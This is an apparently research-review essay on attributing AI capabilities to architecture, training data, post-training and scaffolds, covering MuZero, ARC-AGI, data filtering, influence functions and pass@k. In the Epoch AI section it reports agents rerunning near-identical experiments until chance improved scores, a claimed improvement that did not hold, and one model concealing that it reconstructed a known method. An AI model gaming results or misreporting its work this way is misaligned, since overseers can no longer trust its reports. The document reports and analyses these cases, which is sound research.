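MuZero was the best reply to the rest of the argument. Marcus had predicted that DeepMind probably would not do as well if it removed more of the built-in knowledge. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries, and MuZero planned moves without being given the rules. Tree search and convolution remained, but they are much less specific. Neither contains a fact about Go, and MuZero also used both to play Pac-Man.

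Those two are also the parts Marcus considered most important, and the evidence that tree search matters is strong. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network played the move it gave the highest probability. Search also matters during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training with a method that doesn't use search, it learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Marcus would be "astonished" if such a program learned Go as quickly without convolution or something similar, but none of these experiments tested that.

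### Does building knowledge in pay?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) describes the history of Go programs as part of a pattern in which researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems. According to Sutton, this helps at first but later holds the systems back, and general methods that use more computation overtake them. In the 1970s, for example, speech recognition programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones. Sutton attributes this pattern to computation getting cheaper. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computation will find human knowledge valuable, but within a few years far more becomes available, and methods that can't use it fall behind. Sutton recommends building in only search and learning, and leaving out even concepts such as space, objects and symmetries.

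The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, which argues that people still put human knowledge into these systems, but now do it when they design the network, choose the training regime and label the data. His main example is convolution. A network could in principle learn that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture, but Brooks expects this to take many orders of magnitude more computation than building it in. Sutton's essay acknowledges that modern vision systems use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which fits awkwardly with its advice to leave out symmetries.

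Brooks also warned that brute-force training was becoming too expensive to sustain. That hasn't stopped developers so far, and the success of language models is good evidence for Sutton's prediction about which methods win as computation grows. But that prediction is compatible with Brooks's point that people still design the winning systems. Brooks's point matters more for attribution, because a system that beats its rivals with less built-in knowledge may still depend heavily on the built-in knowledge that remains.

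Sutton's argument also assumes plenty of training data. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) examines a system that gets almost none. The system, CompressARC, attempts the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must supply the missing half of another pair. CompressARC's network has only 76,000 weights, which are set randomly for each puzzle and then trained for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles.

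CompressARC looks for a short description of the puzzle. The network turns random noise into a complete set of grids, including the missing one. Training reduces the amount of information needed to reproduce the known grids. This information consists of adjustments to the noise and corrections of the network's mistakes. The missing grid doesn't count toward the total, so the network fills it in using whatever pattern describes the others most briefly.

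The program in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* isn't pretrained, but it still contains a lot of knowledge. Liao and Gu call its architecture "heavily engineered". By default, it treats all colors alike and treats a rotated or mirrored puzzle like the original. It has operations for shifting a pattern by one cell and for extending it in a straight line. A standard image network trained on one puzzle at a time solved only 0.75% of the puzzles, but it also had a different training objective, so its lower score isn't due to the architecture alone. Liao and Gu say they used the benchmark's training puzzles to improve their design, although the program itself never trained on them.

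In one puzzle, the color of each box depends on whether it is at the top, bottom, left or right of the grid. After training, Liao and Gu found a small table inside the program that matched colors to directions. The architecture provides a place for such a table, along with many others that stayed empty for this puzzle, so only the table's entries came from the puzzle.

### Learning the learning rule

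In all these systems, people designed the rule that turns experience into changes in the weights. DeepMind has started to automate the design of this rule as well. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a population of agents learns to play many different games, all using the same update rule. An outer process adjusts the rule according to how well the agents do. The rule also determines what the agents learn to predict, and some of these predictions turned out to anticipate large rewards.

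The resulting rule beat all the hand-designed ones on Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the work, it also worked on benchmarks not used to discover it, such as the dungeon game NetHack, so it does not suit only Atari. A rule discovered on a wider variety of games did even better.

In Marcus's formula, part of *a*, the algorithms a system starts with, now comes from experience. The experience belongs to earlier agents, though. A new agent that uses the rule has it from the start, just as it would have a rule that a person had written. People also still design the outer process and choose the games. How much those choices matter is hard to say, because there have been few comparisons between ways of learning such rules, according to Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement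 Learning Algorithms?*

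## Knowledge in the training data

Designers can often choose whether to put a piece of knowledge into a system's architecture or into its training data. AlphaGo Zero's designers put their knowledge of the Go board's symmetry into the data by adding rotated and reflected copies of each position. Someone who inspected only the network's architecture would miss this knowledge, even though people supplied it.

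### How designers' knowledge gets into the data

The simplest way is selection. Developers choose pretraining text based on beliefs about what is worth learning, and these beliefs can be wrong. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which automatic quality ratings disagreed with measures of how useful the text was for training. In other experiments, models trained on a limited pool of text several times. Carefully filtered text eventually did worse than unfiltered text because the models had nothing new left to learn from it.

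Demonstrations carry methods as well as answers. A worked solution to an equation also teaches the order of steps that its writer prefers.

Designers can also generate training data with a program. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training language models on abstract sequences before ordinary text. The sequences contain no facts about the world, and a few lines of code can describe them. Starting with these sequences sped up later training and improved results on language, code and informal math. The paper compares this to giving the model an "algorithmic reasoning prior". A user of the finished model would see only that it reasons better, and might credit the architecture or the web text for the improvement.

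In reinforcement learning, knowledge can enter through the reward. AlphaGo Zero's reward depended only on who won. If its designers had added points for capturing stones, they would have taught it that captures are good, which is a poor guide in positions where the best move sacrifices stones. Extra rewards for apparent progress are called shaped rewards. Part of the strategy of a program trained on them comes from whoever decided what counts as progress, even though the program may look self-taught because it has never seen a human game.

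### Recall, procedure and discovery

A model can reach a correct answer in three ways. Suppose someone asks for the slope of the line through the points (1, 2) and (3, 8). The model may recall the answer, 3, because this exact question was in its training data. It may apply a procedure it has practiced, subtracting the heights (8 − 2 = 6) and the horizontal positions (3 − 1 = 2), then dividing the first result by the second. Or, if it has never encountered that procedure, it may discover it by working out that the difference in height divided by the difference in horizontal position measures steepness.

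Changing the numbers in the question exposes a model that has only memorized the answer, but a practiced procedure works just as well on the new numbers. The boundary between procedure and discovery is less clear, because most discoveries combine known procedures in a new way. Discovery is also relative to the system, so a model that works out the slope formula unaided has discovered it, even though mathematicians have known it for centuries.

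### Practice on look-alike tasks

The static ARC puzzles each follow a different rule, which was supposed to make practice useless. Chollet had argued that developers can otherwise give a system skill at a task by training it on enough data. But *ARC-AGI-3* describes a way around this safeguard. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the style of the benchmark and solve them. A program checks the solutions, the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and the cycle repeats. This can produce millions of puzzles, enough that a new one is rarely very different from something the model has practiced. The model still hasn't seen the private test puzzles, so a good score on them rules out recall but not practice on similar puzzles.

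Some competitors do this openly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition used a lot of synthetic data and trained on each test puzzle's examples while solving it. The winner scored 24% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

Outsiders have to look for clues about what a commercial model learned in training. A language model can receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, while people see the same grids in color, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither the color code nor ARC-AGI, but the model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and called 6 magenta. Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green, so the model could not have worked this out from the puzzle. A lucky guess is also unlikely, because even if the model had the ten colors but not their order,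 guessing would match both digits only about once in 90 tries.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that ARC data is well represented in the model. The model may have picked up the code from the web, where it appears in public software for displaying the puzzles, so Google need not have trained it on look-alike puzzles. ARC Prize leaves open whether the exposure was deliberate. Knowing the code doesn't reveal the solution to a private puzzle, but the testers could no longer assume that the model was seeing this type of puzzle for the first time, so its score may partly reflect practice.

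Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI systems reason reliably only in domains that their training data covers well and where their answers can be checked. They said that separating knowledge from reasoning still requires new ideas. Without a system that keeps the two apart, researchers have to distinguish them by experiment.

### Retraining without some of the data

The most direct experiment is to retrain the model without the material in question. If an ability disappears, the model needed that material to learn it, at least when trained this way.

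In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and the same architecture. For the strictest version, a program removed every document containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". This cut about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the midtraining documents. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged midtraining documents and restored almost half of them. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

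A model can do well on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. To test whether the knowledge was really missing, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

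The team then checked whether the knowledge was missing or just hidden, since a little further training can often revive hidden knowledge. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to remove, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. For comparison, the team took a model trained on unfiltered data and trained it to suppress the dangerous knowledge, but the suppression quickly wore off with further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The two kinds of model had looked similar on the first tests, but only the filtered ones lacked the knowledge.

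The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. They had lost facts but could still read and use a scientific text. Attribution studies can therefore separate recall from a general procedure by removing data, as long as they test both.

A keyword filter also removes a lot of harmless science, so a model may do worse because it lacks background knowledge, not the dangerous facts. An ability that survives filtering is hard to interpret because the model may have learned it from related text. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite an experiment that removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text. The models still learned to handle the construction from related ones. Someone unaware of those related phrases might have mistaken this for a built-in grasp of grammar. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that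 filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

Retraining requires a new training run to test each guess. Influence functions can be used to find the documents behind a given answer. They estimate how much less likely the model would be to give that answer if it had trained without a particular document.

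Training on a document pushes each weight up or down a little. For any answer, one can also calculate the push that would make the answer more likely. A document gets a high score if its push points in the direction the answer needs:

influence ≈ (answer's push) · H⁻¹ · (document's push)

In a model with only two weights, a document that pushes them by (2, 1) and an answer that needs (3, −1) would score 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5 before the correction H⁻¹. The correction is necessary because the rest of the training data holds some weights in place more firmly than others. For a large model, H has too many entries to compute, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC.

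Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to distinguish recall from procedure. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and scored 5 million training documents for their influence on each model's answers to 80 questions. Half of the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The others required simple math, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line.

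The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the math questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, although many of the intermediate results appeared elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents tended to explain the method instead. On all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included code or a formula for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whatever the numbers were.

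These results suggest that the models used a procedure for math and something closer to recall for facts. Ruis and colleagues searched only part of the training data and acknowledged that they could have missed documents that mattered more. They considered this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed another weakness of EK-FAC. They trained a model on invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so they knew which documents contained each fact. EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but only 45% when it appeared in 50. Simple keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive made-up names.

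This weakens the evidence from the math questions, because the web repeats results like 3 × 7 = 21 so often that the method may have missed some documents containing the answers. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since the web also repeats well-known facts, and the method often found those.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to words the model already predicts confidently. The standard calculation multiplies each word's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. Once a model has learned a fact, p may be 0.99 for the word that states it, which reduces that word's contribution to a hundredth, and the filler around it dominates the document's score. Leaving out this factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

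Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence functions by retraining small models with and without sentences that show a certain property, such as the match between "the boy" and "himself". They then looked at whether those sentences received high influence scores for the full model. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but did not always have the property. The theory behind influence functions is also shaky, because the formula assumes that training ended at a point where no small change to the weights would help, and developers of language models rarely train for that long.

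A high influence score therefore needs further checking. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt to make a model less toxic by using influence functions to score documents for their contribution to its toxic output, then removing those with the highest scores. Removing the top 10% reduced toxicity by 10% at most, while removing half reduced it by a third and noticeably worsened the model's performance on ordinary text. Many of the high-scoring documents were harmless but shared common words with toxic ones. After the researchers corrected for this and targeted individual words instead of whole documents, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level.

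Some developers of larger models no longer try to estimate influence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the training passages most similar to an output, and presents them as a stand-in for influence, not a causal account. Similar passages may help a user check a fact, but the model might have produced the same answer without being trained on them.

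### Date cutoffs

The third method relies on publication dates. If researchers published an idea after a model's training data ended, the model cannot have memorized it from their paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. AI agents had to invent a method for post-training language models. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

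GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from applying methods Sol already had access to, not from discovering a new one. Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but its method produced none. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until random variation produced a better score, and neither was open about this in its write-up.

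The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and both did better. Astra had the highest score. It based its method on a partial reconstruction of SDPO without disclosing this, and it searched the code it had been given for "SDPO". Owen and Bye attribute Astra's result mostly to memory.

Newer models also tend to be more capable, so not all of the difference can be credited to memory. A fairer comparison gives the paper to one copy of a model and withholds it from another. Fable 5 still fell short of the original result when Epoch gave it the text, so knowing the idea was not enough to carry it out. This evidence concerns a single invention, though, and a different one might have been easier to find.

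Cutting off internet access stops a model from looking things up but, unlike a date cutoff, does not limit what it learned in training. In an experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents without internet access produced no fundamentally new method, and the components of the best solutions all resembled published ones. The agents could have recalled these components from training or arrived at them independently.

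A model's exact cutoff can be hard to determine because developers add newer material in later stages of training, and outsiders often have to estimate the dates by asking the model about events, as Shankar (2026) does in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*. Ideas also circulate before publication, so testing a model on a problem with no published solution doesn't fully rule out that it learned the relevant ideas from its training data.

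Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much earlier cutoff. According to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026), he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

A system that passed could not have recalled the theory, provided that its training data contained nothing from after 1911. This is hard to ensure, because a digital copy of an old book may include a modern introduction. Post-training would also have to avoid today's math and physics problems, which might teach the system later techniques.

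We would learn less from a pass about how the system had found the theory. By 1911, physicists already had special relativity, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. A system might combine these using techniques it had practiced on older physics. Whether that counts as discovery depends partly on the definition, and a strict enough definition would exclude Einstein's work too. The examiners would also have to avoid hints, since a prompt that suggests describing gravity as curved space gives away much of the solution. If they ran the system 10,000 times and picked the attempt that looked most like Einstein's theory, some of the knowledge would come from the examiners.

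A system's failure to find general relativity would be harder to interpret. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed to find it too, and a system might fail for lack of data, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on.

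## Whether post-training adds an ability or brings one out

Reinforcement learning can raise a language model's math scores by tens of points without worked solutions, using only feedback on whether each answer passed a check. The model may have learned to do something new or become reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

Researchers call it elicitation when post-training makes a model reliably show an ability it already has. Capability creation means giving the model an ability it lacked. An elicited ability comes mainly from pretraining. The distinction also matters for safety testing. A model can score zero on a test whether the ability is hidden or missing, but Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that someone with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability, while teaching a missing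 one takes more information.

### Why a higher score doesn't settle it

Developers often penalize a model during reinforcement learning for drifting too far from the base model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use a standard formula for the best result this kind of training can reach:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

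Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that was right 1% of the time ends up right 99.6% of the time, although the base model could have produced every one of those answers. If the right answer started with a probability of one in a billion, the same training would raise it only to about one in 45,000, so it would still almost never appear in a test.

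To tell these cases apart, researchers give the base model many attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 8% chance (0.99²⁵⁶) of failing 256 times in a row, so its pass@256 is about 92%. Training that makes it succeed every time raises pass@1 from 1% to 100% but pass@256 only from 92% to 100%, so the training may have only made the model more reliable.

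In practice nobody knows p. Researchers collect n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This gives the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. They then average over the problems in the benchmark.

Training can also lower pass@k. For example, a base model might solve one of a test's two problems 10% of the time and the other 2% of the time. If the trained model solves the first 95% of the time and the second never, average pass@1 rises from 6% to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

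### Evidence that training brings abilities out

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in many models. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on math, code and questions about images. The base models for math had 7 to 32 billion weights and went straight into reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, the largest base model was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts.

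In a separate run, Yue and colleagues followed one model through training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell, possibly because its answers had become too similar. Making its output more random helped a little, but the base model still did better at large k. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. These were about as probable as the base model's own typical solutions, which suggests that it could already produce them. This check covered only two problems, so the pass@k curves are the stronger evidence.

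Distillation had a different effect. A student model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every k tested, so distillation added something the base model lacked.

More recent work agrees in part. *What Broke & Why* reports that training a model with 14 billion weights raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that this kind of training does not expand what a model can do. However, pass@4 through pass@16 rose by almost 5 points, so someone who stopped at 16 attempts would have concluded the opposite.

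*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 grade-school math problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, judging by its single most likely answer. The untrained model could already solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and even one random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average.

The training method helps explain these results. Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times and each attempt gets a score relative to the group:

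advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, it scores well above the group's average, and training makes it more likely. But if all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems.

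As a remedy, a teacher model wrote solutions to a few problems near the limit of what the student could solve, 20 in each of three rounds. The student imitated these before continuing with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The student could solve more problems, but the gain came partly from the teacher's solutions.

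None of this shows that reinforcement learning cannot create abilities. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. One side wins every game, so even a very weak player gets wins to learn from, whereas a language model that fails a math problem on every attempt has no successes to learn from.

### Evidence that training can add something

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems to control exactly what went into pretraining. A program generated each problem from a diagram of arithmetic steps, then wrote it as a story about, for example, animals in a zoo. The number of steps set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

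During pretraining, the models saw problems with 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on new problems of that length but left pass@128 unchanged, as in the results of Yue and colleagues. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could solve only occasionally. Zhang and colleagues call this range of difficulty the edge of competence. They concluded that real gains require both room for improvement after pretraining and practice problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

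Another experiment tested whether a model could carry its skills over to a new kind of story. Reinforcement learning failed when pretraining included none of the new stories, or only 0.1%. With 1%, all very simple problems, the models learned to solve 20-step problems in the new setting. Pretraining supplied a small but necessary part of the ability, and reinforcement learning added much of the rest.

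In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues started reinforcement learning much earlier than usual, on copies they saved while pretraining a model with 1 billion weights. Reinforcement learning raised one copy's score on grade-school math from about 2% to 18%, though that copy had been pretrained on only 4 billion tokens. Both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. When supervised fine-tuning came first, as it usually does, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

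Bansal and colleagues attribute the narrowing to supervised fine-tuning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the math models that Yue and colleagues tested had skipped that stage too. The studies more likely disagree because the half-trained models had far more left to learn. They also allowed different numbers of attempts. In the earlier study, some base models overtook their trained versions only after dozens or hundreds of attempts, and Bansal and colleagues did not go beyond 32.

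Some runs on the earliest copies failed to improve, and reinforcement learning helped less on competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly math text to pretraining made reinforcement learning work much better on those problems, while making the model four times larger did not. So the pretraining data still strongly influenced what reinforcement learning could achieve.

Agents might gain more from post-training because they can collect information while they work. *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, describes training an agent to search large collections of documents. Because answers received graded scores, the researchers measured the best score among k attempts. After three rounds of training on biomedical questions, the agent's best of two attempts beat the untrained agent's best of 16. On another task, the researchers identified questions that the untrained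 agent had failed in all 16 attempts and left them out of training. The trained agent solved 37.2% of these questions at least once in 16 attempts.

*KARL* presents this as direct evidence of new capabilities, but 16 attempts are too few to show that. An agent with a 2% chance of solving a question on each attempt has a 72% chance of failing all 16. If training raises its success rate to 10%, it has an 81% chance of solving the question at least once. The question can then move from "unsolved" to "partly solved", even though the agent could sometimes solve it before training. The untrained agent would have solved some of these questions if it had tried another 16 times. The result comparing two attempts by the trained agent with 16 by the untrained agent is more impressive, but the untrained agent might still catch up with hundreds of attempts.

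During a long search, the agent in *KARL* has to summarize its earlier work to save space. Another experiment varied which model did the searching and which wrote the summaries. With the untrained model in both roles, accuracy was 44%. Using the trained model only for searching raised this to 46%, and using it only for summarizing raised it to 54%. With the trained model in both roles, it was 57%. Much of the gain therefore came from better summaries, and the untrained model could presumably already summarize to some extent.

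*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did not improve a small web-browsing agent beyond what supervised training had achieved. On one set of tasks where reinforcement learning did not help, imitating an expert raised the base model's score by 30 points. The paper attributes the failure to a lack of room for improvement on the tasks, not to the method.

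The largest model in these studies is *Ring-Zero* (2026), which has a trillion weights and had no supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It scored 84.2% on problems from a 2026 math competition after the first stage of reinforcement learning and 92.5% after the second. These are pass@1 scores, which on their own don't show how much of the ability was new.

During the first stage, the developers of Ring-Zero updated the reference model, which the penalty uses to measure drift, to the latest version every 400 steps. In the earlier example, one round of training raised the probability of an answer from one in a billion to one in 45,000. A second round with the same settings, starting from there, would raise it to about one in three. Longer training could therefore, in principle, make rare answers much more likely, if the model produces them often enough to be rewarded for them.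 Results so far are mixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites a long training run in which a model kept learning to solve more problems on some difficult coding tasks but reached a plateau on others.

### How far to trust pass@k

A base model can get credit for an ability it lacks if it guesses correctly. Answers on the AIME, a competition often used in these studies, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 23% chance of producing the correct answer at least once in 256 tries, and a 64% chance in 1,024.

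To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25 grade-school problems and for 5 out of 6 AIME problems, not counting an ambiguous case. In the coding results, lucky guesses are less of a concern because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by chance. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the overall pattern, though they could explain the result on an individual problem.

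The choice of k is harder to defend. If k is too small, a rare ability looks like a missing one, but with enough attempts even a program that picks words at random would eventually write a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. One sensible choice is to give the base model about as many attempts at each problem as the trained model had during training. If the base model still fails, training has done more than repeated sampling could. Publishing both models' full curves also helps, because readers can see whether they cross.

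The pass@256 criterion can also mislead when solutions are long. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is around 0.02%. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. The criterion would count this as a new ability, but the model could already do every step and has only become more consistent. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that gains at large k don't prove that a model has found strategies outside its original range, although they are the clearest practical sign available.

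### Better ways to put the question

Li and Liu propose distinguishing elicitation from creation by a model's accessible support, meaning everything it can practically produce within a given budget for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviors within that range more likely, and creation extends the range. The definition must include a budget because a language model gives nearly every sequence of words some tiny probability, so almost nothing is strictly impossible for it.

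Some researchers distinguish rare answers, which turn up if a model is sampled often enough, from answers that require a long series of unlikely steps. Rewarding final answers works for the first kind. The second kind usually requires something more, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for individual steps, or a tool that supplies new information.

This also means that the name of the training method doesn't settle whether an ability was created or elicited. Supervised fine-tuning can create an ability if the examples come from a better model, and reinforcement learning may only elicit one. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but they attribute this to its combination with search, interaction or new information. They offer no single way to measure accessible support, so a claim that training created an ability can't be more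 precise than the budget stated with it.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tests a model before training to measure how often it produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step when told exactly what to do. A model that already produces complete solutions mainly needs to become more reliable. A model that can carry out the steps but not combine them has to learn the combination, and one that lacks some of the steps has to learn those first.

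Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the leading digit to the end, and the second adds 3 to the leading digit, dropping any carry. Applying both in turn changes 48213 to 82134 and then to 12134. Three small models learned each operation separately and almost perfectly. Qu also trained some copies on 100 examples that combined the two. All the copies then received the same reinforcement learning on combined problems. The table shows their scores on new problems before and after the reinforcement learning.

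| Model | Combined examples seen | pass@1 | pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| | 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| **Gemma-3-1B** | None | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| | 100 | 55% → 98% | 63% → 99% |
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| | 100 | 5% → 31% | 7% → 32% |

Without combined examples, two of the models learned nothing from reinforcement learning, although they knew both operations. Gemma did learn, but Qu found in the training logs that it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning could reward those rare successes, so it did not have to create the ability from nothing.

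Gemma's improvement was still more than elicitation. The model went from solving almost none of these problems to solving about half of a new set, so it had learned a way of combining the operations that it could apply to new strings. Qu also cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models already knew two functions separately. Through reinforcement learning, they learned to apply one function to the result of the other, and could then use this skill in new settings. In such cases, it is more informative to say that reinforcement learning taught the models to combine abilities they already had from pretraining or fine-tuning.

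Testing the parts separately can mislead too. Some models in Qu's study had seen the second operation only in combined examples. They almost always failed when asked to perform it alone, yet used it correctly within complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the test of individual steps has not yet been shown to predict anything that the rate of complete solutions does not.

Donoway and colleagues suggest counting how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples. A model that gives the correct label a probability of ½ needs 1 more bit of information to identify it, and one that gives it ⅛ needs 3. The excess description length compares the cost of each training label, just before the model learns from it, with the average cost of a new label after training:

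excess description length = sum of (cost before learning − final average cost)

If encoding four labels takes 6, 3, 1 and 1 bits, and the trained model needs 1 bit for each new label, it has absorbed 5 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 7 bits. With random labels, the total is about zero, because memorizing them doesn't help predict new ones.

The measure can distinguish between models that both start with a score of zero. A model asked about 2 + 2 might answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may be enough to show it which kind of answer to give. Learning a subject with many separate parts takes many more examples, and each one may become more useful once the model has seen nearly all the parts. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer, so that learning the format doesn't look like learning the subject. They have so far defined the measure only for training on labeled examples,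 and researchers would have to adapt it for reinforcement learning.

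## Knowledge in the scaffold around the model

A new scaffold can raise a model's score by tens of points without changing its weights. Some scaffolds give the model general tools, such as a memory or a place to run code. Others contain part of the solution. The two kinds are often hard to tell apart, and in 2026 this led to a public dispute over ARC-AGI-3.

### General and task-specific scaffolds

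*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) divides an agent into a language model, general scaffolding and task-specific scaffolding. General scaffolding, such as a file system, a command line or a routine for summarizing long conversations, stays the same for every task. Designers write task-specific scaffolding for one family of tasks. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, such scaffolding might sort the agent's observations by level and attempt.

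The most specific scaffold contains the answers. ARC Prize itself released one that replays the moves of human players and scores 100% on the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* uses it to explain why the official leaderboard excludes scores on those games. The help is usually harder to spot, because designers can give the model a strategy without revealing the rules of any game.

A scaffold can supply knowledge through the prompt. Before each game, Rodionov's agents receive a general description of ARC-AGI-3. It says that later levels usually build on earlier ones, that the same actions always produce the same results, and that the first four actions commonly mean up, down, left and right. ARC Prize's launch prompt included none of this, so the player had to discover it. An agent that knows a game is deterministic can repeat a sequence that worked before, while one that doesn't know may use actions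 to check. All of Rodionov's agents get the same description, so it is fair to compare them with each other, but not with models on the official leaderboard.

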